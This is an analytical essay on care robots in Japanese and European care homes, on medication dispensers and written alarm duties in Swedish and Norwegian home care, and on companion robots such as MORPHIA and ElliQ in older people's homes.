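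One of the robots was Pepper, a humanoid about four feet tall that staff used to lead exercise sessions. Wright described its use in *Robots Aren't the Solution to Elder Care*, an episode of the podcast Tech Won't Save Us. Carers had to explain every day what Pepper was. Residents at the back could not see it properly or make out its high-pitched voice, and few of them followed its instructions, so a carer stood next to it, copied its movements and repeated what it said. Pepper also needed a Wi-Fi connection, which the home didn't really have.

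Wright sees this as deskilling, because the carer used to lead sessions by talking with residents and responding to them, but was now imitating a machine. Residents also gained little from Pepper that the carer alone could not have given them, although Wright says they were interested in the robot and staff enjoyed having it there.

The lifting robot Hug also created extra work. A carer positions a resident over its arm, presses a button to raise them, wheels the machine to a bed, chair or toilet, and lowers them. Staff had to fetch Hug before every lift and put it away afterwards, because someone might trip over it or press a button by mistake if it were left in a corridor or bedroom. According to *Can 'Robots Won't Save Japan' Save Robotics?* (Hundt, 2024), a robotics researcher's review of Wright's book, the machine was too large for some rooms and hallways.

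Wright says the engineers who developed such devices did not always regard fetching and storing them as work. As far as he knew, the institute's engineers visited a care home only once in the three months he spent with them. He concluded that the three robots shifted human labour rather than replacing it, since carers spent less time with residents and more time looking after machines. Even a few minutes an hour mattered to staff who were already running from one call to the next.

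Field studies of other humanoid robots have had similar results. *Ethical Design of Social Robots in Aged Care* (Yuan, Coghlan and colleagues, 2023) reviews 18 studies from residential care. It finds that robots can burden caregivers and restrict their freedom to care well, and notes that today's social robots cannot look after older people without a caregiver's help. Earlier researchers had proposed studying the resident, the carer and the robot together. Yuan and colleagues add the designer, because good care with a robot also depends on decisions made long before it arrives. Pepper's designers chose its height, for example, and the carers at Sakura could not increase it.

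A trial in Helsinki shows how much it matters whether a robot's makers stay. The robot, Välkky, has a head, arms and hands, and a nurse operates it remotely with a virtual-reality headset and joysticks. Nettleton, Brown and colleagues followed it in 2023 on a ward for patients recovering from strokes (*Välkky's voyage on to a hospital ward*, 2024). A person controlled the robot at all times, so autonomy could not have caused its problems.

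The biggest problem was the network. The head of nursing said she had asked "a hundred times" whether it would work, and people always assured her it would. When the project team arrived, there was no dedicated connection. Whenever the signal dropped, Välkky slowed or stopped, and the trainers had to restart it. One manager had expected training to take a few hours, but it took far longer. Postponed sessions put a heavy strain on one nurse, whose other work could not wait.

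Unlike in Barcelona, the roboticists worked on the ward and acted quickly on complaints. Most of the nurses felt sick in the headset until the engineers adjusted it and the cameras. A digital twin of Välkky in the company's British laboratory let them make changes overnight. Even so, the nurses struggled to find anything useful for the robot to do, and one said, "I can't be helpful or anything like that". Nettleton and colleagues report that the nurses' commitment later revived and that staff and patients grew fond of Välkky. They refuse to call the trial a success or a failure. They have much stronger evidence that people grew fond of the robot than that it gave practical help, which matters to a hospital deciding whether the robot is worth its nurses' time.

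The most favourable results come from Germany, where Felix Carros and others tested Pepper in care homes, once for ten weeks and once for three months. Staff and residents helped to design the robot's functions. Carros (2024) concludes in *Design, Development and Sensemaking of Human-Robot Interaction in Care Settings* that such robots can assist care workers but not replace them. Once staff had built the robot into their daily routine, it could give them small breaks and motivate residents to do mental and physical exercises. The same model of robot did better there than at Sakura. Staff involvement may explain the difference, but so may the residents' health or the software. Carros was also evaluating functions he had helped to develop.

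Even in these projects, care workers had misgivings. *Fears about Social Robots in Nursing* (Carros, Jockisch and colleagues, 2023) collects worries heard over seven years of work with robots in nursing homes. Some staff feared they would have to organise their work around a robot's need for structure. Others feared they would share responsibility for a harmful system because they had told residents it was safe. The first fear describes fairly well what happened to the woman who ran the music session in Barcelona.

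### Choosing who could use the robot

Staff in Barcelona selected residents by health before the robot arrived, whereas staff at Sakura began to restrict access only after seeing how residents behaved with Paro, the robot seal. Staff and many residents liked Paro at first. Then an older man discovered a zip on its underside and kept trying to take off its fur. Staff thought this was dangerous because of the machinery underneath, so they moved Paro to a table he could not reach.

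In a second, harder case, a woman with dementia whom Wright calls Ito became deeply attached to the seal. She took it back to her room, put it to bed and talked to it, often in tears. Eventually she refused to eat or sleep unless it was beside her. Some carers thought Paro was good for her and stimulated her. Others worried it was making her dementia worse by drawing her away from other people and into a world of her own. In the end, staff decided they had to supervise the seal and limit residents' time with it, and quite often they put it out of reach.

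Hundt objects that the staff and Wright paid too little attention to Ito's perspective. Drawing on research by and about disabled people, Hundt suggests that a resident like her may find a communal room overwhelming and use the seal to calm herself or as an excuse to be alone. In that case, an intense attachment could be a sign that the seal is helping, and taking it away and urging her to socialise could deny her autonomy and remove a source of relief. Hundt does not claim to know whether this was true of Ito, and does not claim that care homes should buy Paro, which is expensive and adds to the work of staff.

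The objection is strong because the behaviour that worried the staff can support either decision. A woman who will not eat without the seal is at risk if someone takes it away, so her refusal might be a reason to leave it on the table at mealtimes. Her tears could mean distress, or relief at having someone to talk to. Staff could have recorded for a week or two how well she ate and slept with and without the seal. They could also have asked her, though with dementia her answers might have changed from day to day.

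Staff in an Austrian hospital's dialysis unit disagreed just as much about a Paro called Stella. Patients there lie attached to a machine for about four hours every other day. Ahlin and Mann (2025), in *Ambiguous animals, ambivalent carers and arbitrary care collectives*, report what Anna Mann saw during fieldwork on the patients' quality of life. The unit's psychologist had seen a nearby nursing home's Paro and wanted one, but the unit would not pay the €4,000. The psychologist persuaded a pharmaceutical company to sponsor it and named the seal after the company.

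No one on the staff reported any training. The psychologist asked the head nurse to offer Stella to patients, which the nurse did as a joke, asking one man whether he needed a cuddle. Speaking to a doctor about the seal, she said, "I can NOT stand her!", and she told Mann that she had an ethical problem with an artificial animal that imitated human feelings. Stella also made more work for the nurses. Before a patient could hold the seal, they had to test the patient for resistant bacteria, wait for the result, disinfect the seal and spread an extra sheet on the bed.

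At lunch one day, the nurses argued about the robot seal. One thought it sad that patients now needed "an animal on batteries" to keep them satisfied. Others asked what the alternative was, and whether it mattered as long as the patient was happy. Some said the seal was unhygienic, although the hospital's hygiene department had approved it. A nurse had told the only regular user, a 75-year-old woman whom the researchers call Frau Hermann, that she did not need it. When Frau Hermann replied that the doctor had recommended it, the nurse asked whether she would also jump out of the window if the doctor told her to.

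Ahlin and Mann call such behaviour ambivalence, meaning that people are both drawn to something and put off by it. They prefer this term to "resistance to technology", which managers and engineers often use. They offer two explanations for the ambivalence. First, staff did not know how to treat a robot seal because it was neither clearly a machine nor clearly an animal. Second, the seal affected each profession differently. It competed with the nurses' work of comforting patients by being there, complemented the psychologist's work and hardly affected the doctors' work.

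The second explanation is more convincing, partly because the unit was well funded and its staff were not overworked, so exhaustion can't explain the objections. But it is hard to separate from the simpler explanation that the nurses had to do the cleaning and the psychologist did not. Ambivalence also describes the nurses as a group better than it describes the head nurse, who seems to have been quite sure of her opinion.

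Frau Hermann lived alone, and her husband was in a nursing home with Alzheimer's disease. On 1 March 2017, Mann watched her brush the robot seal's fur and heard her say that she had fallen in love with its eyes. Five days later, staff read out a note saying that she no longer wanted the seal because she was embarrassed. A nurse said she understood, since the other patients had been shaking their heads. Nobody discussed it further.

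When Mann returned in 2022, a doctor remembered another reason. Frau Hermann had found a boyfriend, who spoke badly of the seal and told her that she was not a baby any more. Ahlin and Mann accept both explanations, but the doctor said that the relationship began in the autumn of the year Mann was there. If that was 2017, it began too late to explain a decision in March. The other patients' reactions are the better-supported cause, since a nurse mentioned them at the time. Those patients had no duty to care for Frau Hermann and probably did not know that their reactions would deprive her of something she enjoyed.

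### Failure or responsible decision?

Use of the robots ended in different ways. At Sakura, the director decided after the trials that none of the three had saved staff enough time, according to Anne Allison's review of *Robots Won't Save Japan* in *Pacific Affairs*. In Barcelona, Temi was deliberately dropped from the music session but otherwise seems to have gradually fallen out of use. Such gradual disuse may be common. Managers and staff at other Japanese homes, and robot companies, told Wright in interviews that people had largely stopped using their robots within a few months.

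The lifting robot Hug supports the view that this was a failure of adoption. More than 80% of Sakura's care workers reported back pain, and Allison's review puts back problems caused by lifting at 58%. Hug addressed this problem, but staff rejected it almost at once, saying that it looked frightening and that residents wouldn't like it. When residents tried it, a couple found it uncomfortable but others said it was fine. The carers went on lifting people by hand, which harms carers and may also endanger residents if a carer's back gives way during a lift.

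Another concern is that staff may overlook what residents want. Allison was most struck that some residents did not mind the robots or welcomed them, especially Paro, while the staff objected. Carers who refuse a device on behalf of people who would like to use it may be protecting their own idea of good care. Ito and Frau Hermann both lost something they evidently valued, and a nurse had tried to talk Frau Hermann out of it.

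A robot may also fail because staff have too little time to learn to use it and too little technical support. Six or seven weeks is a short time to learn a new way of working, and in Barcelona the roboticists were rarely there. Välkky improved noticeably when engineers responded overnight. On this view, the people who planned the trial are mainly responsible for the failure, because they relied on a caregiver's spare time to keep the robot running. The criticism is fair for the Barcelona project, but Välkky had excellent support and still did little that was useful.

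The argument for treating disuse as responsible starts from the staff's job, which was to care for residents. Yuan and colleagues judge robots by the political theorist Joan Tronto's account of care, in which carers must notice what a person needs, take responsibility for meeting the need, do the work competently and then check how the person has received it. The decision about the music session fits this account closely, because removing the robot gave residents back a form of contact they had lost. The case of the man with the zip is similar. Staff found a specific danger and moved the seal out of his reach while leaving it available to others.

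The carers at Sakura also accepted some technology. As Wright told Jason Danely in *Relatives and Robots*, they used iPads for their records, and the home later bought robot vacuum cleaners, which took over floor cleaning that nobody wanted to do. Their objection to Hug was partly moral. They wanted to care with their own hands, and one said that the machine moved residents "like a piece of luggage". Wright found that carers built relationships through constant talk and touch, including during lifting, and an engineer who counts only the weight lifted will miss the loss of that contact.

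Staff may also need to refuse a robot on behalf of residents who cannot easily refuse it themselves. Some care workers told Carros and colleagues they feared that residents would go along with a robot because they felt too weak or dependent to say no. A carer who puts the robot away might therefore be acting on the resident's behalf. But carers could use the same argument to justify a good deal of paternalism unless they first try to find out what the resident wants.

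To stop using a robot responsibly, people should therefore have a reason that concerns the residents or the staff, ask those affected, consider what will happen without the robot and tell the maker what went wrong. Going by the researchers' account, the music session does well by this standard. The rejection of Hug does only moderately well. Staff tried it with residents and gave a serious argument about dignity, but rejecting it left their back pain untreated. Wright notes that most staff did not use ordinary slings either. A responsible refusal would at least have included another way to protect their backs.

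The way Stella's use ended is harder to defend. Frau Hermann had the right to stop, and nobody should have pressed the seal on her. But she stopped out of embarrassment, and the staff regretted her decision and moved on to the next patient. A nurse could have asked whether she would like to have the seal behind a curtain or in another room.

Temi's gradual disuse was mostly harmless because nobody depended on it. Abandoning a device that calls for help would be much riskier. Temi's scripted functions included alerting emergency services or relatives, and a family who had read about this might assume that the robot was watching over their mother. If staff then left it switched off, it would not send the alerts the family was counting on. A home can reasonably decide to stop using such a device, but the manager has to tell residents and families and make sure that a person takes over its tasks.

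## Medication dispensers in Nordic home care

A medication dispenser is a locked machine in a person's home that releases pills at set times and alerts care staff if the person doesn't take them. Nordic home-care services place dispensers with older people who would otherwise need several visits a day just to receive their tablets. A dispenser that stops working can do more harm than a Temi robot left switched off, because its user may depend on it for every dose.

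A dispenser does not choose the medicines, and Matthias's argument about learning machines does not apply to it because it does not learn. But a single dose involves a doctor, a pharmacy, a nurse, a carer, a supplier and the patient, and each could plausibly blame another when a dose goes wrong. Some Swedish municipalities have therefore written down who must do what, which makes dispensers a good test of how far written duties can prevent a responsibility gap.

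### One missed dose

A pharmacy packs each dose in its own sachet and delivers the sachets as a roll. A nurse checks the roll against the current prescription, and a specially trained carer loads it into the dispenser, usually for one or two weeks at a time. When a dose is due, the dispenser sounds and lights up, and the patient presses a button to release the sachet. If the patient doesn't take it, the dispenser locks it in a separate compartment for staff to empty, according to *Rutin gällande läkemedelsautomat* (2024), the written procedure of Sundsvalls kommun, a municipality in northern Sweden. Locking away the missed dose also stops a confused patient from taking two doses at once.

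Växjö kommun's *Evondos Larmhantering* (2023) sets out how the municipality, in southern Sweden, handles alarms from medication dispensers made by Evondos, a Finnish company. If a client has tablets due between 8.00 and 10.00 and sleeps through the signal, an alarm goes to the home-care unit's alarm phone at 9.30, half an hour before the time for taking the dose runs out. It arrives as a text message or a call. Between 21.30 and 7.00, alarms go to the night patrol instead.

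The carer who has the phone calls the man. If he answers in time, she reminds him to take his tablets. If he answers after the time has run out, she drives over and hands him the tablets. She also drives over if he doesn't answer. If he answers from his daughter's house, she calls the nurse, who decides whether he should skip the dose or get it when he comes home.

Those 30 minutes are a safeguard that demands little of the carer, who can often finish what she is doing before she responds. A carer who gets an alert from a bed monitor, by contrast, may have only seconds before the resident falls. A nurse must also look through the remote system every day for alarms that nobody has dealt with, so if the carer overlooks the message, the nurse might find it the next morning. That is soon enough for many medicines, but not for one that the patient needs every few hours.

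The system also sends an alarm when the dispenser loses its power or network connection, jams, runs empty or is forced open. Silence from a dispenser is therefore a clearer sign that it is working than silence from a bed monitor. The battery lasts about 24 hours, so the night patrol may leave a power cut for the day staff to handle. This is sensible, but someone has to remember to tell them when the shift changes.

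### The duties on paper

The municipalities of Växjö and Sundsvall both list duties by role. Växjö kommun's *Evondos* (2023) covers the home-care units, and Sundsvall's procedure also covers a central team for digital care.

| Role | Växjö | Sundsvall |
|---|---|---|
| Municipality's responsible nurse | Is responsible for the document that lists the duties | Decides guidelines and procedures for handling medicines |
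| Patient's nurse | Assesses the patient, orders the dispenser, enters the settings, watches alarms and follows up | Has the final say on who gets a dispenser, follows up, and hears from staff about untaken doses |
| Unit manager | Has at least five carers trained to load dispensers, makes sure staff follow procedures, and checks the alarm chain with the nurse | Joins the assessment, provides enough staff, and sets up the alarm chain with the digital team |
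| Home-care staff | Load the dispenser, answer alarms, and check on other visits that it works | Load the dispenser, answer alarms, and report changes to the nurse |
| Digital care team | No such role listed | Registers patients, organises training and creates the alarm chain |
| Supplier | Gives support on weekdays from 8 to 20 | Gives support from 8 to 23 and helps with training |

This is far more than most of the Japanese facilities had for their robots. A carer in Växjö who gets an alarm at night can look up what to do, and if nobody comes, the family can find out who should have gone.

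But the documents have weak points. In Växjö, the nurse and the unit manager must together make sure the alarm chain is correct, so each may assume the other has checked it. The municipality also asks the whole team to work towards making the dispenser the first choice for anyone who needs help with medicines. That goal could make it harder for the nurse to say no, even though the nurse is supposed to judge freely whether a dispenser suits a patient.

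The supplier has few duties in either document, and Växjö's helpline is closed at weekends. If a dispenser jams on a Saturday, the home-care staff and the nurse have to manage without the helpline. Dispenser instructions on the website of Falkenbergs kommun, another Swedish municipality, favour the supplier more. They make the care organisation responsible for judging whether the service suits the user, for the settings and for the accuracy of its staff's entries, and they exempt the maker from responsibility for wrong entries. Much of this is fair, since the maker never meets the patient. But a maker can design a system that rejects incomplete entries, and a disclaimer gives it less reason to do so.

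### Who is responsible for the pill

In Sweden, a doctor and patient normally decide together whether the health service should take over responsibility for the patient's medicines. A municipal nurse then usually decides whether the patient gets a dispenser. The national guidance on this process is *Läkemedelsautomater* (2024), from SKR, the association of Swedish municipalities and regions. SKR is not a government agency, but the National Board of Health and Welfare commented on the revised text.

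Dispensers are meant for people whose memory or hands are too unreliable to manage without one, but who can still follow its prompts and get the tablets to their mouths. Taking over a person's medication is justified when their cognitive ability is failing and they can no longer be responsible for taking the right medicine at the right time. If only their hands are failing, the doctor can decide on self-care instead, which leaves the patient responsible while home-care staff help with the packaging.

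The health service can take over two steps in a patient's medication. Handing over a medicine means giving it to the patient or to someone else who will administer it, and administering it means getting it into the body. SKR says the health service should never take over more than the person needs. For a typical dispenser user, the service takes over only the first step. The patient has to be able to take the tablets alone and remains responsible for doing so.

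The moment of handover is obvious when a carer gives a patient medicine in person. SKR admits that it is less obvious with a dispenser and that people have debated it, but holds that the handover takes place when the carer loads the machine. At that point, the carer checks the patient's identity, the medicine, the strength, the dose and the times, and signs. Whatever the dispenser does over the next 14 days counts as digital support for the patient's own medicine-taking.

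This interpretation fits the regulations, which do not mention dispensers, but it has an odd result. A carer who loads the machine on 1 March signs for a tablet due on 14 March. The patient is then responsible for remembering to take it, even though the provider took over the medication because the patient's memory was failing. To offset this, SKR says the provider must train the patient and follow up for as long as the need lasts. If the provider is unsure whether the patient can cope, it can add a video call at each dose.

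After signing, staff still have to come when the alarm sounds. If a missed dose harmed the man in Växjö, the signature from loading day would matter much less than whether the dispenser still suited him and whether anyone had answered the alarm.

Municipalities also differ in how they apply the law. Sundsvall, which revised its procedure two months after SKR published its guidance, requires the doctor to write a self-care certificate because the nurse does not carry out the last step of administering the medicine. According to SKR, swallowing a tablet requires no self-care decision if the patient can do it unaided. SKR also warns against mixing self-care with health care, since a health service that is only partly involved cannot meet its obligations.

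In Sweden, the duties that follow a failure depend on who provides the dispenser. When the health service provides it, the service must investigate any incident or near miss promptly and notify the Swedish Medical Products Agency of any malfunction that has caused or could cause death or serious harm. When social services provide the same dispenser as help with self-care, they have no duty to investigate or notify, and SKR concludes that the risk of unsafe use is greater. Someone who buys or rents a dispenser privately has to handle the alarms alone or with relatives.

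### How many alarms to expect

The case for dispensers rests mainly on the staff time they save. For *Värdet av läkemedelsrobotar*, Gralén, Nilsson and Lindgren (2021) of the Swedish Institute for Health Economics surveyed four municipalities with 229 users in total. Evondos paid for the study and helped find the municipalities. Dispensers gave each user an average of 2.93 doses a day, which the researchers estimated freed 45 minutes of staff time per user per day. Many of those doses fell within the same two hours as a visit the user was getting anyway, and excluding these doses lowers the estimate to 28 minutes.

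Nobody timed any visits. Three of the municipalities used a standard time of three to five minutes for handing over medicines, excluding travel. The fourth used 15 minutes, including travel, and Gralén and colleagues applied that figure to all four. The result therefore assumes that every dose from the machine replaces a separate 15-minute visit, which comes to nearly two visits a day on the cautious count.

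An unpublished Finnish study that counted actual visits casts doubt on the Swedish estimate that a dispenser saves nearly two visits a day. The 238 people in the study had 11,669 visits in the eight weeks before they got dispensers and 9,424 in the eight weeks after. That is a drop of 19%, or about one visit per person every six days. The comparison may understate the savings, since people often get a dispenser when their need for help is growing, and without one they might have needed more visits than before. Even so, the gap between the two figures is too large to ignore. A municipality that cuts its staff based on the Swedish estimate could have too few people to answer alarms.

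The estimate leaves out alarm handling. The 229 users received about 671 doses a day, so if 1% of doses failed (an illustrative figure), there would be six or seven alarms a day across the four municipalities.

Actual alarms may be more frequent, because many are not caused by a faulty machine. *Digitala hjälpmedel i samverkan*, a draft planning guide from Region Dalarna in Sweden, draws on experience from pilot municipalities and advises planning for about four alarms per patient per month, one of which requires a home visit. For 229 users, that would be about 30 alarms and seven or eight home visits a day.

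The alarms still add little work in total. If a phone call takes five minutes and a visit 15, four alarms take half an hour per patient per month, while the dispenser frees 14 hours even by the cautious estimate. Timing is the harder problem, because a manager could schedule the visits that the dispenser replaces but can't schedule the smaller number that alarms require. Patients take many of their medicines first thing in the morning or just before bed, so alarms probably come when carers are helping other people get up or go to bed.

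### One person on call in Södertälje

The private care company Capio placed medication dispensers with 109 patients in Södertälje, near Stockholm, between 2018 and 2022, with 24 to 41 machines in use at a time. *Läkemedelsrobotar i Södertälje* (Jaranka and Röjvall, 2022) reports on the project for Capio, using data collected by Evondos. Of 116,971 doses, the dispensers failed to release 503, or 0.43%. Nobody reported a wrong medicine or a wrong dose. Soon after installation, a couple of patients turned out to be unable to use the machine, and staff went back to giving them their medicines by hand.

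From the project's start until early 2021, every evening and weekend alarm went to the project leader, Alex Jaranka. The report calls this the project's greatest challenge. The first year's budget included 225,000 kronor for handling these alarms, but the staffing plan gave project leadership only 10% of a position. An outside on-call service, PR-vård, eventually took over the alarms.

Someone had to be reachable every evening and weekend for more than two years, which must have been a greater burden than the calls themselves. The 503 failures come to about one every three days, counting both day and night. Calculating staff time in minutes per alarm leaves out this time on call. The arrangement also put patients at risk, because there might have been no one else to respond if Jaranka had fallen ill or lost the phone.

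PR-vård's written procedure is more robust, but much can still go wrong. If the patient answers the phone and can take the medicine with guidance, the problem is resolved. If nobody answers, the on-call team has to find out whether PR-vård, a relative or the home-care service has a key. An on-call doctor may have to decide whether to have the door forced. Two paths in the procedure end with an instruction to wait and send an incident report to the home nursing service.

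Jaranka and Röjvall write that staff went out and gave the medicine by hand in all 503 cases, and that patients therefore received more than 99.6% of their doses. That is hard to reconcile with a procedure under which some patients have to wait. Patients may also not take the medicine that the dispenser releases. To show that the chain worked, the company would have had to log when someone answered each alarm and whether the patient eventually took the dose.

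### What the public record contains

Few individual dispenser failures are public in the Nordic countries. In Sweden, care providers must report serious avoidable harm to the health and social care inspectorate under a rule called lex Maria, but reports about dispensers and inspectorate decisions on them are hard to find, and some cases may never have become public. Municipalities that provide dispensers through social services don't have to notify the Medical Products Agency. Of the four municipalities that Gralén and colleagues surveyed, one treated the dispenser as self-care, and another generally did.

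The clearest public record of a technical fault is the manufacturer's own *Urgent Field Safety Notice* (Evondos, 2019), issued in August, which warned of an error in the software that passes alarms along the chain. If an administrator had added someone to the chain without entering an e-mail address, the system texted the first person but did not pass the alarm on to anyone else. Evondos acknowledged that this could endanger patients who had not received their medicine. The notice mentions no injury. The company filled in the missing addresses itself, began monitoring the chains automatically and promised a corrected version by the end of September.

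With this fault, an alarm could go unanswered even if everyone in the home-care service did their duty. Suppose the first carer in the chain was helping someone in the shower and relied on the alarm to go to a colleague. The colleague never received it, and the nurse might not have found it until the next day. A manager investigating afterwards would first suspect the carer, who had not answered a text message, and then the administrator, who had left the address blank. Under a disclaimer like the one in Falkenberg, the maker might even have tried to call the blank address a wrong entry. But the error was in the maker's software and the maker was the one able to find it, so this would have been a moral crumple zone rather than a responsibility gap.

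In Norway, the public record is more about how municipalities organise their services than about the machines. The health authorities audited dispensers nationwide in 2024, and the Norwegian Board of Health Supervision's *Summary in English* concludes that municipalities "lack sufficient oversight of their own services".

*Avslutning av tilsyn* (2025), a letter from the county governor (Statsforvalteren), who supervises municipal health services, describes one such breach in the municipality of Stjørdal and how it ended. How well staff followed up dispenser users depended on the individual employee, and the municipality did not keep to the review dates it had set. A patient could therefore get worse without anyone noticing and stop getting necessary medicines. A briefing on another audit, *Tilsyn elektronisk medisineringsstøtte* (2024), contains almost the same criticism, except that this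 municipality had no practice of setting review dates or trial periods.

Reviews matter because suitability for a dispenser is often temporary. *Electronic medication dispensers finding the right users* describes an early Norwegian pilot with 16 users, several of whom stopped because of cognitive problems or because they felt insecure. A woman with early dementia may handle the machine well in January and no longer understand its signal in September. The nurse who approved the dispenser in January made no mistake, but someone has to reassess the user later. In Stjørdal, whether that happened evidently depended on who was at work.

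Other municipalities did better. Statsforvalteren's *Tilsynsrapport elektronisk medisineringsstøtte hos hjemmeboende eldre Overhalla kommune 2024* (2024) found no breach in how Overhalla allocated dispensers, trained users and followed them up. Aukra, a municipality on Norway's west coast, also did well in its audit, and its staff credit careful assessment and regular reviews. Yet Aukra had to replace all its dispensers twice because of technical faults, the magazine Helsefag (2026) reports. The inspectors examined whether the municipality chose suitable users, trained them and followed them up, so the audit results don't measure how often dispensers break down.

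Accounts from people who use dispensers are mostly favourable, but many come from the care services themselves. The North Iceland Healthcare Institution's *Medication dispensers in home healthcare have proven their value* (April 2026) reported good results since 2022. A small trial by Degerfors kommun in Sweden had more mixed results. Four patients were very satisfied and felt more independent, but staff had technical trouble and too few dispensers to get used to them. The municipality saw no large time savings. Independent evaluations from 2025 and 2026 that track what happens to the patient after an alarm seem to be rare, if they exist at all.

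### Do written duties help?

Written duties clearly help with one problem, which is establishing who must respond to an alarm. When a dispenser in Växjö reports an untaken dose, somebody has that duty, and everybody can know who it is. There is no responsibility gap if that person ignores the alarm without a good reason, or if a nurse never looks at the list of unhandled alarms.

The Stjørdal case shows that a written duty is not enough, because the municipality had set review dates and then missed them. Stjørdal carried out a risk analysis and introduced a checklist that staff use every time they change the medicine cassette, to judge whether the dispenser still suits the patient. Before closing the case, the county governor also required the municipality to check ten patient records. It found no deviations, but this is modest evidence because the sample was small and the municipality reviewed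 its own records. Statsforvalteren's *Oppfølging av tilsyn* (2024) describes stricter demands on another municipality, Orkland, which the governor asked for the results of monthly checks and for its incident records from April to November.

The checklist is probably a good remedy, since the carer who changes the cassette sees the patient regularly. Like the remedies in the Japanese casebook, it also gives the carer another task. This can be fair if the manager allows time for it and a nurse acts on the answers. Otherwise, the carer will have ticked a box saying that the patient could manage, and may be the first to be blamed if something goes wrong.

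When a dispenser raises an alarm, Växjö kommun tells the carer to make a home visit if the patient doesn't answer, but it sets no time limit for a missed dose and doesn't explain what to do if she can't leave the person she is with. Its documents assign the visit, but only the managers and politicians who decide on staffing can ensure that someone is free to make it. A carer who was alone when two people needed her at once has a good excuse, and the question becomes whether those who decided that one carer was enough are responsible.

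Whether enough carers remain depends on how the time saved by dispensers is used. Jaranka and Röjvall did not reduce working hours during their project, and they suspect this is one reason staff liked the dispensers so much. They expect that a permanent scheme would have to cut hours to pay for itself. Region Dalarna advises managers to tell staff that dispensers are not meant to reduce staff numbers. Yet in its worked example, an invented municipality has to cut staffing by the equivalent of 1.6 full-time jobs to cover the rent of 50 dispensers, mainly by using fewer temporary workers.

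Such savings may be reasonable, since carers have more useful work to do than delivering sachets, and many patients prefer not to wait at home for them. But a municipality should first find out how many carers it needs to answer the alarms. For a few months, it could record how long each alarm went unanswered, what the carer was doing when it came and whether the patient got the dose. If patients regularly wait too long in the early evening, the municipality needs another carer at that hour, and a more detailed list of duties would not fix the delay.

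## Companion and communication robots in private homes

A companion robot in a private home may not be backed by a care service like the one in Växjö, where a paid carer will eventually drive over if a patient ignores her medication dispenser. If the robot freezes on a Friday evening, its 80-year-old owner may have to deal with it with only the help of a daughter two hours away and a helpline.

Robots that do physical work in private homes are still unusual. ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026) covers one of them, but describes the helpful, lifelike home robot as still mostly a pipe dream. The robots more common in older people's homes mainly talk, give reminders and connect their owners to relatives. These robots can hardly crush or drop anyone, so the greater danger is that a family relies on the robot to detect trouble and it fails to, or that it detects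 trouble and nobody responds.

### What a private home lacks

*Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes* (Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues, 2026) compares the two settings. Care homes usually have staff on site, regular rounds and rules about whom to call. In private homes, relatives, visiting carers or community services provide the support, often with long gaps between visits. Trained care workers can reset or move a device, and the care home may have its own technicians. A household has to use remote support, find someone nearby or manage alone, and relatives often set up and troubleshoot the device.

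Care homes must also satisfy auditors and follow aged care regulations, whereas private homes mostly come under consumer protection and general privacy and safety law. Record-keeping varies between households. A daughter who helps her father restart a robot over the phone has no incident form to fill in and no manager to send it to. Failures in private homes therefore leave few records, and much of the evidence comes from developers, manufacturers and people whom researchers asked to imagine a robot.

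*Living with a robot at home* (Hung, Case and colleagues, 2026) reports that the robot NAO had trouble with local dialects in a trial with older people in the Netherlands. Another robot, Bomy, gave reminders and offered memory games in New Zealand retirement villages, but its screen sometimes stopped responding during a game. When the robot Temi didn't understand residents in Barcelona, a caregiver rephrased their questions, but someone who lives alone has to work out for herself whether the robot has broken down or just misheard her.

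Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that a robot keep its basic functions when the network fails and show clearly which services are unavailable. They also want evaluators to measure how long a system takes to recover from a fault. In a private home, recovery time will depend largely on who is around. A grandson who lives upstairs might fix a frozen screen in five minutes, but it might stay frozen for days if he visits once a week.

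### Three weeks with MORPHIA

The design of the German robot MORPHIA centres on the older person's relatives. *The MORPHIA Project* (Wengefeld, Schuetz and colleagues, 2022) describes a communication tablet mounted on a mobile robot that can deliver messages itself. This is meant to overcome the weaknesses of ordinary phones and tablets, which an older person has to understand, keep charged and hear ringing. Relatives, friends, paid carers and others in the person's care network can also steer the robot remotely.

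When a call comes in, the robot searches the flat for the person. It also carries meals and small belongings, reminds the person about medicines and comes when someone presses a call button. TU Ilmenau (2023), the university that led the project, says that relatives who live far away can use the remote control to check on the home.

Five people tried the robot for two weeks each between August and November 2021. By the end of the project in 2023, 13 people with an average age of 76 had used it for a total of 41 weeks without technical experts present. TU Ilmenau calls this a new international standard in assistance robotics. The average of about three weeks per person is long enough to find many technical faults but too short to show whether a family will keep using the robot once the novelty wears off.

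The participants also had more people around to help than the phrase "without technical experts" suggests. They were in residential facilities run by AWO, a German welfare organisation, and their carers and the facilities took part throughout. If the robot got stuck behind a door, an AWO carer might have freed it, or a relative might have steered it out. TU Ilmenau does not report how often anyone had to help, or who did. A family could learn more about living with the robot from a log of every stoppage, including how long it lasted and who ended it, than from the total number of weeks of testing.

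Remote control relieves the older person of some work, but it changes what others can expect of relatives. Suppose a son calls his mother and she doesn't pick up. He could ring a neighbour or try again later, as he would without the robot, but now he can also drive a camera through her flat to see whether she is on the floor. If she has fallen and he didn't look, his sister may ask why. He now has a forward-looking responsibility that he may never have agreed to.

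Sharing access among several people doesn't necessarily make the mother safer. If a son, a sister, a neighbour and a home-care nurse can all check on her, each may assume that another has done it, which is the problem of many hands within one family. The Swedish municipalities deal with this by writing down who answers the alarm at which hour, and a family could draw up a similar rota. But relatives have jobs and go on holiday, and a family has no manager who can call in a replacement.

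### ElliQ in New York State

ElliQ, made by Intuition Robotics, is a stationary tabletop device that chats with its owner, suggests activities, places video calls and gives reminders to drink water or take medicine. New York's Office for the Aging gives it to older people to reduce loneliness. WAMC's *New York matches AI robots to isolated seniors* (2023) cautions that the device does not suit everyone.

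The programme started with a pilot of more than 800 people. The Star's *For older people who are lonely, is the solution a robot friend?* (2024) reported that by July 2024 New York had handed out roughly 900 devices and made the programme a recurring part of the state budget, at about $700,000 a year. That is nearly $780 per device a year. In March 2026, Hoodline's *Lonely New York Seniors Turn To Talking Robots For Company* (2026) cited an Associated Press figure of about 750 of 900 devices deployed. The programme has evidently not grown much, and some of the other 150 devices may have come back from people who died, moved or didn't want them. The company is expanding elsewhere, and Intuition Robotics (2026) announced what it called a landmark reimbursement across Washington State.

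ICAA's *[ROBOPAL] ElliQ cuts loneliness by 95% among NYC older adults* (2023) reported the best-known result from New York, a 95% reduction in loneliness, based on the pilot, whose data on well-being were unpublished. The maker, Intuition Robotics, repeated the figure in *The Impact Of The State-Funded Program On Older New Yorkers* (2024) and added that users interacted with the device more than 30 times a day. But The Star, citing a report from the Office for the Aging, gives what is probably the same number as the share of users who said the robots were "helpful in reducing loneliness and improving well-being".

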